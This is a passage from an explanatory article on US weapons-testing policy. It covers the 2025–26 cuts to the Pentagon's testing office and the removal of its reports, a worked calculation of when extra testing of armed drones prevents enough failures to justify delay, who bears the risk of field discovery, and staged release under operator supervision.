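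The Pentagon has published no analysis that would settle the matter. Congress gave DOT&E 60 days to report on the effects of the reorganisation, and the office had missed the deadline by May 2026. In June it was still studying its staff and workload. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report*, published in March 2026, states that the office "continued its mission to ensure adequate testing".

### Changes since June 2026

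On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed links to 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which cites Bloomberg. Readers now need a card that the Pentagon issues to its staff and some contractors. A defence official said the links were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

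The worry is reasonable, since a program can now compare thousands of pages in minutes. But removing the reports hides little from foreign intelligence services, which have had 25 years to copy them. POGO found that the files were still at their old addresses on 17 August, and it has archived copies. It also points to two laws, one requiring an unclassified version of each annual report and the other requiring the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress online. Allied armies and small drone companies, however, may no longer know where to find the lessons of earlier failures.

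Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. In a non-binding statement accompanying an $839 billion defence spending bill, other lawmakers credited DOT&E with preventing "catastrophic failure" of weapons, Capaccio reported for Bloomberg. The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for DOT&E to do its job. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's audit shows the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement.

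A House draft of the next defence bill would require DOT&E's deputy directors to be senior executives (U.S. Congress). The 2025 reorganisation had abolished those posts, whose holders had roughly the standing of a two-star general. Rank matters when a tester must tell a general that a favoured weapon does not work. A later text, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill when printed on 8 December and also covers the availability of the annual reports.

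### What four more weeks of testing would buy

To see when waiting is worthwhile, suppose a new drone has an unknown fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 sorties. Four more weeks of testing would allow 400 trials, with a 33% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If the army issued the drones now, units would fly 5,000 sorties in those four weeks and see the failure about five times.

They would meet it less often if engineers repaired it quickly. The expected number of failures before the repair is

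k + rT

where k is the number of failures before somebody recognises the fault, r is the number of failures per week, and T is the number of weeks before the repair reaches the units. With 1,250 sorties a week, r is 1.25. If engineers recognise the fault the first time and repair every drone within two weeks, the units will suffer 1 + 1.25 × 2 = 3.5 failures.

Testing first has a 33% chance of preventing all of these failures. Otherwise the units will meet the same fault four weeks later. On average, the extra tests prevent about 1.2 failures (0.33 × 3.5), and the army gives up 5,000 sorties.

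If each failure destroys a $1,000 drone, the tests save about $1,200, or 23 cents for every sortie the units miss while waiting. Such a small saving makes the delay hard to justify.

If each failure is an attack that kills three friendly soldiers or civilians, the same tests save about 3.5 lives on average. Early release would then save lives overall only if the drones saved at least one life in every 1,400 sorties, compared with the equipment units already had. A brigade about to lose its position might reasonably believe they would, but an army at peace could not, because its sorties would be training flights.

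However, four weeks of testing leaves a two-in-three chance that units will be the first to discover the fault. Testers would need about 3,000 trials, or 30 weeks at the same pace, for a 95% chance of finding it. With a failure this serious, the army would do better to restrict how units use the drone, or to have testers stage the conditions most likely to cause a wrong attack.

The calculation changes again for common faults. If the drone fails once in ten sorties, two days of testing, or about 30 trials, would have a 96% chance of revealing the fault and would prevent the loss of about 240 drones. The first few days of testing are therefore almost always worth the delay, even for a cheap drone in wartime, but the tenth week often is not.

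Officials do not know the failure rate in advance, so they should try several values for it. They should also vary k and T, which can matter as much.

| What happens in the field | k | T (weeks) | Failures before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crews report the first failure and stop flying | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Engineers recognise the first failure, and the repair takes two weeks | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Crews blame jamming for the first nine failures | 10 | 2 | 12.5 |
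| Engineers recognise the first failure, but the repair takes six months | 1 | 26 | 33.5 |
| Nobody recognises the fault | – | – | 65 a year |

Field feedback can only reveal failures that users notice. Crews will notice a drone that crashes in front of them, but they may never learn that a drone without a video link attacked a farmer. The soldier who told Steckler that units stop using whatever goes wrong was assuming that they can tell when something has gone wrong. Testers should therefore spend most of their limited time on failures that users are unlikely to see, even if visible ones are more common.

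The speed of a repair depends on delivering the fix as well as writing it. In 1991 the Army wrote a correction to the Patriot's software within days, but it took another ten days to reach Dhahran. A company that can update every drone over the air has a better case for early release than one whose customers must send drones back to the factory.

Whether a failure can be reversed matters separately from how severe it is. An expensive drone that sinks is a serious loss, but the army can buy another. It cannot undo a death, and it may be unable to undo the consequences of shooting down a neutral country's airliner. Repairing the system quickly after a failure like these can protect people from later harm, but it can't reverse the harm already done.

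### Who bears the cost of discovery

The calculation gives soldiers' and civilians' lives the same weight. Medical researchers testing a new treatment generally need the patients' consent and must stop if the treatment proves too harmful. Soldiers have less freedom than patients to refuse a new weapon, but they accept some danger as part of their work, and a drone that usually works may protect them. Civilians near the front have not agreed to the risk and may gain nothing from the experiment.

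Supporters of early fielding can reply that withholding a drone also puts soldiers at risk without their consent. This argument is fair if no other equipment does the job, but much weaker if the new drone is only slightly better than the one soldiers already have, or if the people in danger are civilians.

It also matters whether testing could have found the failure cheaply. No affordable programme will reveal a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sorties, so an army that discovers one in combat has not necessarily been careless. An army is much harder to defend if it learns from casualties what a day of testing in a cold chamber would have shown. If Steckler is right about the Switchblade, its trouble with jamming is a failure of this second kind, because Russia was known to use jammers.

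Soldiers should at least know what testing has not covered. A crew that knows its drone has never flown in fog can ground it on a foggy morning, or accept the risk if there is a good reason to fly. The army also owes its crews a serious effort to record failures, because otherwise the next unit will suffer the same ones.

When a foreign company tries its drone in Ukraine, Ukrainian crews take the risk, and the company can use what it learns to sell an improved version to armies elsewhere. Ukraine invites these trials and gets equipment and ideas from them, so both can benefit. But a crew whose drone fails during an assault may have had no say in the trial.

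### Releasing a system in stages

An army can release a system with restrictions and lift them as evidence accumulates, instead of issuing it without limits or keeping it on the test range.

For an armed drone, first use can begin with reconnaissance. Units fly the drone unarmed, and its software records what it would have attacked. Suppose the fault in the example makes the drone mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. Units flying 1,250 sorties a week would complete 3,000 in about 17 days, compared with 30 weeks on the range, and each mistake would produce a false report instead of an attack. That is much safer, provided somebody checks the reports before artillery fires on the reported targets.

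Analysts would also have to compare a sample of the drone's choices with ground truth, because the 3,000 sorties would not otherwise show whether those choices were correct. Testers still have to check on a range whether the drone can arm its warhead safely and break off an attack, since unarmed flights do not show this.

The army can also start by giving the drone to a tenth of its units, which will fly 125 sorties a week. With a two-week repair, the expected number of failures falls from 3.5 to 1.25. But these units will fly only 500 sorties in four weeks, which gives a 39% chance of seeing the fault, hardly better than testing on the range. A small release limits the damage from a rare failure but also delays its discovery. It works best for common faults and for problems testers did not think to look for.

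The first units to receive a new drone should include an ordinary unit, one under heavy jamming and one in bad weather, even though commanders may want to give it to their best crews, who will get the most out of it and work around its faults. Otherwise the army will learn how the drone performs in those conditions only after issuing it to everyone.

Close supervision can reduce harm without slowing the discovery of failures. If an operator must approve every attack and catches nine out of ten wrong targets, wrong attacks fall from one in 1,000 sorties to one in 10,000. Each rejected target is also a recorded failure that engineers can study. This works only if operators have time to check each target.

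Supervision also needs a radio link, so units will gather most of their evidence where jamming is light. Their first attacks without supervision may then be their first under heavy jamming. The army could start unsupervised attacks in a place without civilians or friendly forces, such as a closed stretch of sea, and set a short time limit. However, the jamming there may differ from what the drone will face on land.

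Before the first stage, officials should write down what evidence will end it, such as 3,000 scouting sorties with checked results and no friendly vehicle reported as an enemy. If they wait until the results arrive, they will be tempted to accept whatever they have. Someone other than the manufacturer or the purchasing office should judge whether the system has passed. In the United States, DOT&E is an obvious candidate, but its smaller staff would struggle to follow dozens of drones through several stages.

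A commander under attack will want to skip stages of testing and may be right to do so. The army can prepare for this by delivering drones with the attack function locked and giving a named senior officer the authority to unlock it. That officer and the crews should have a list of the conditions in which nobody has tested the drones yet.
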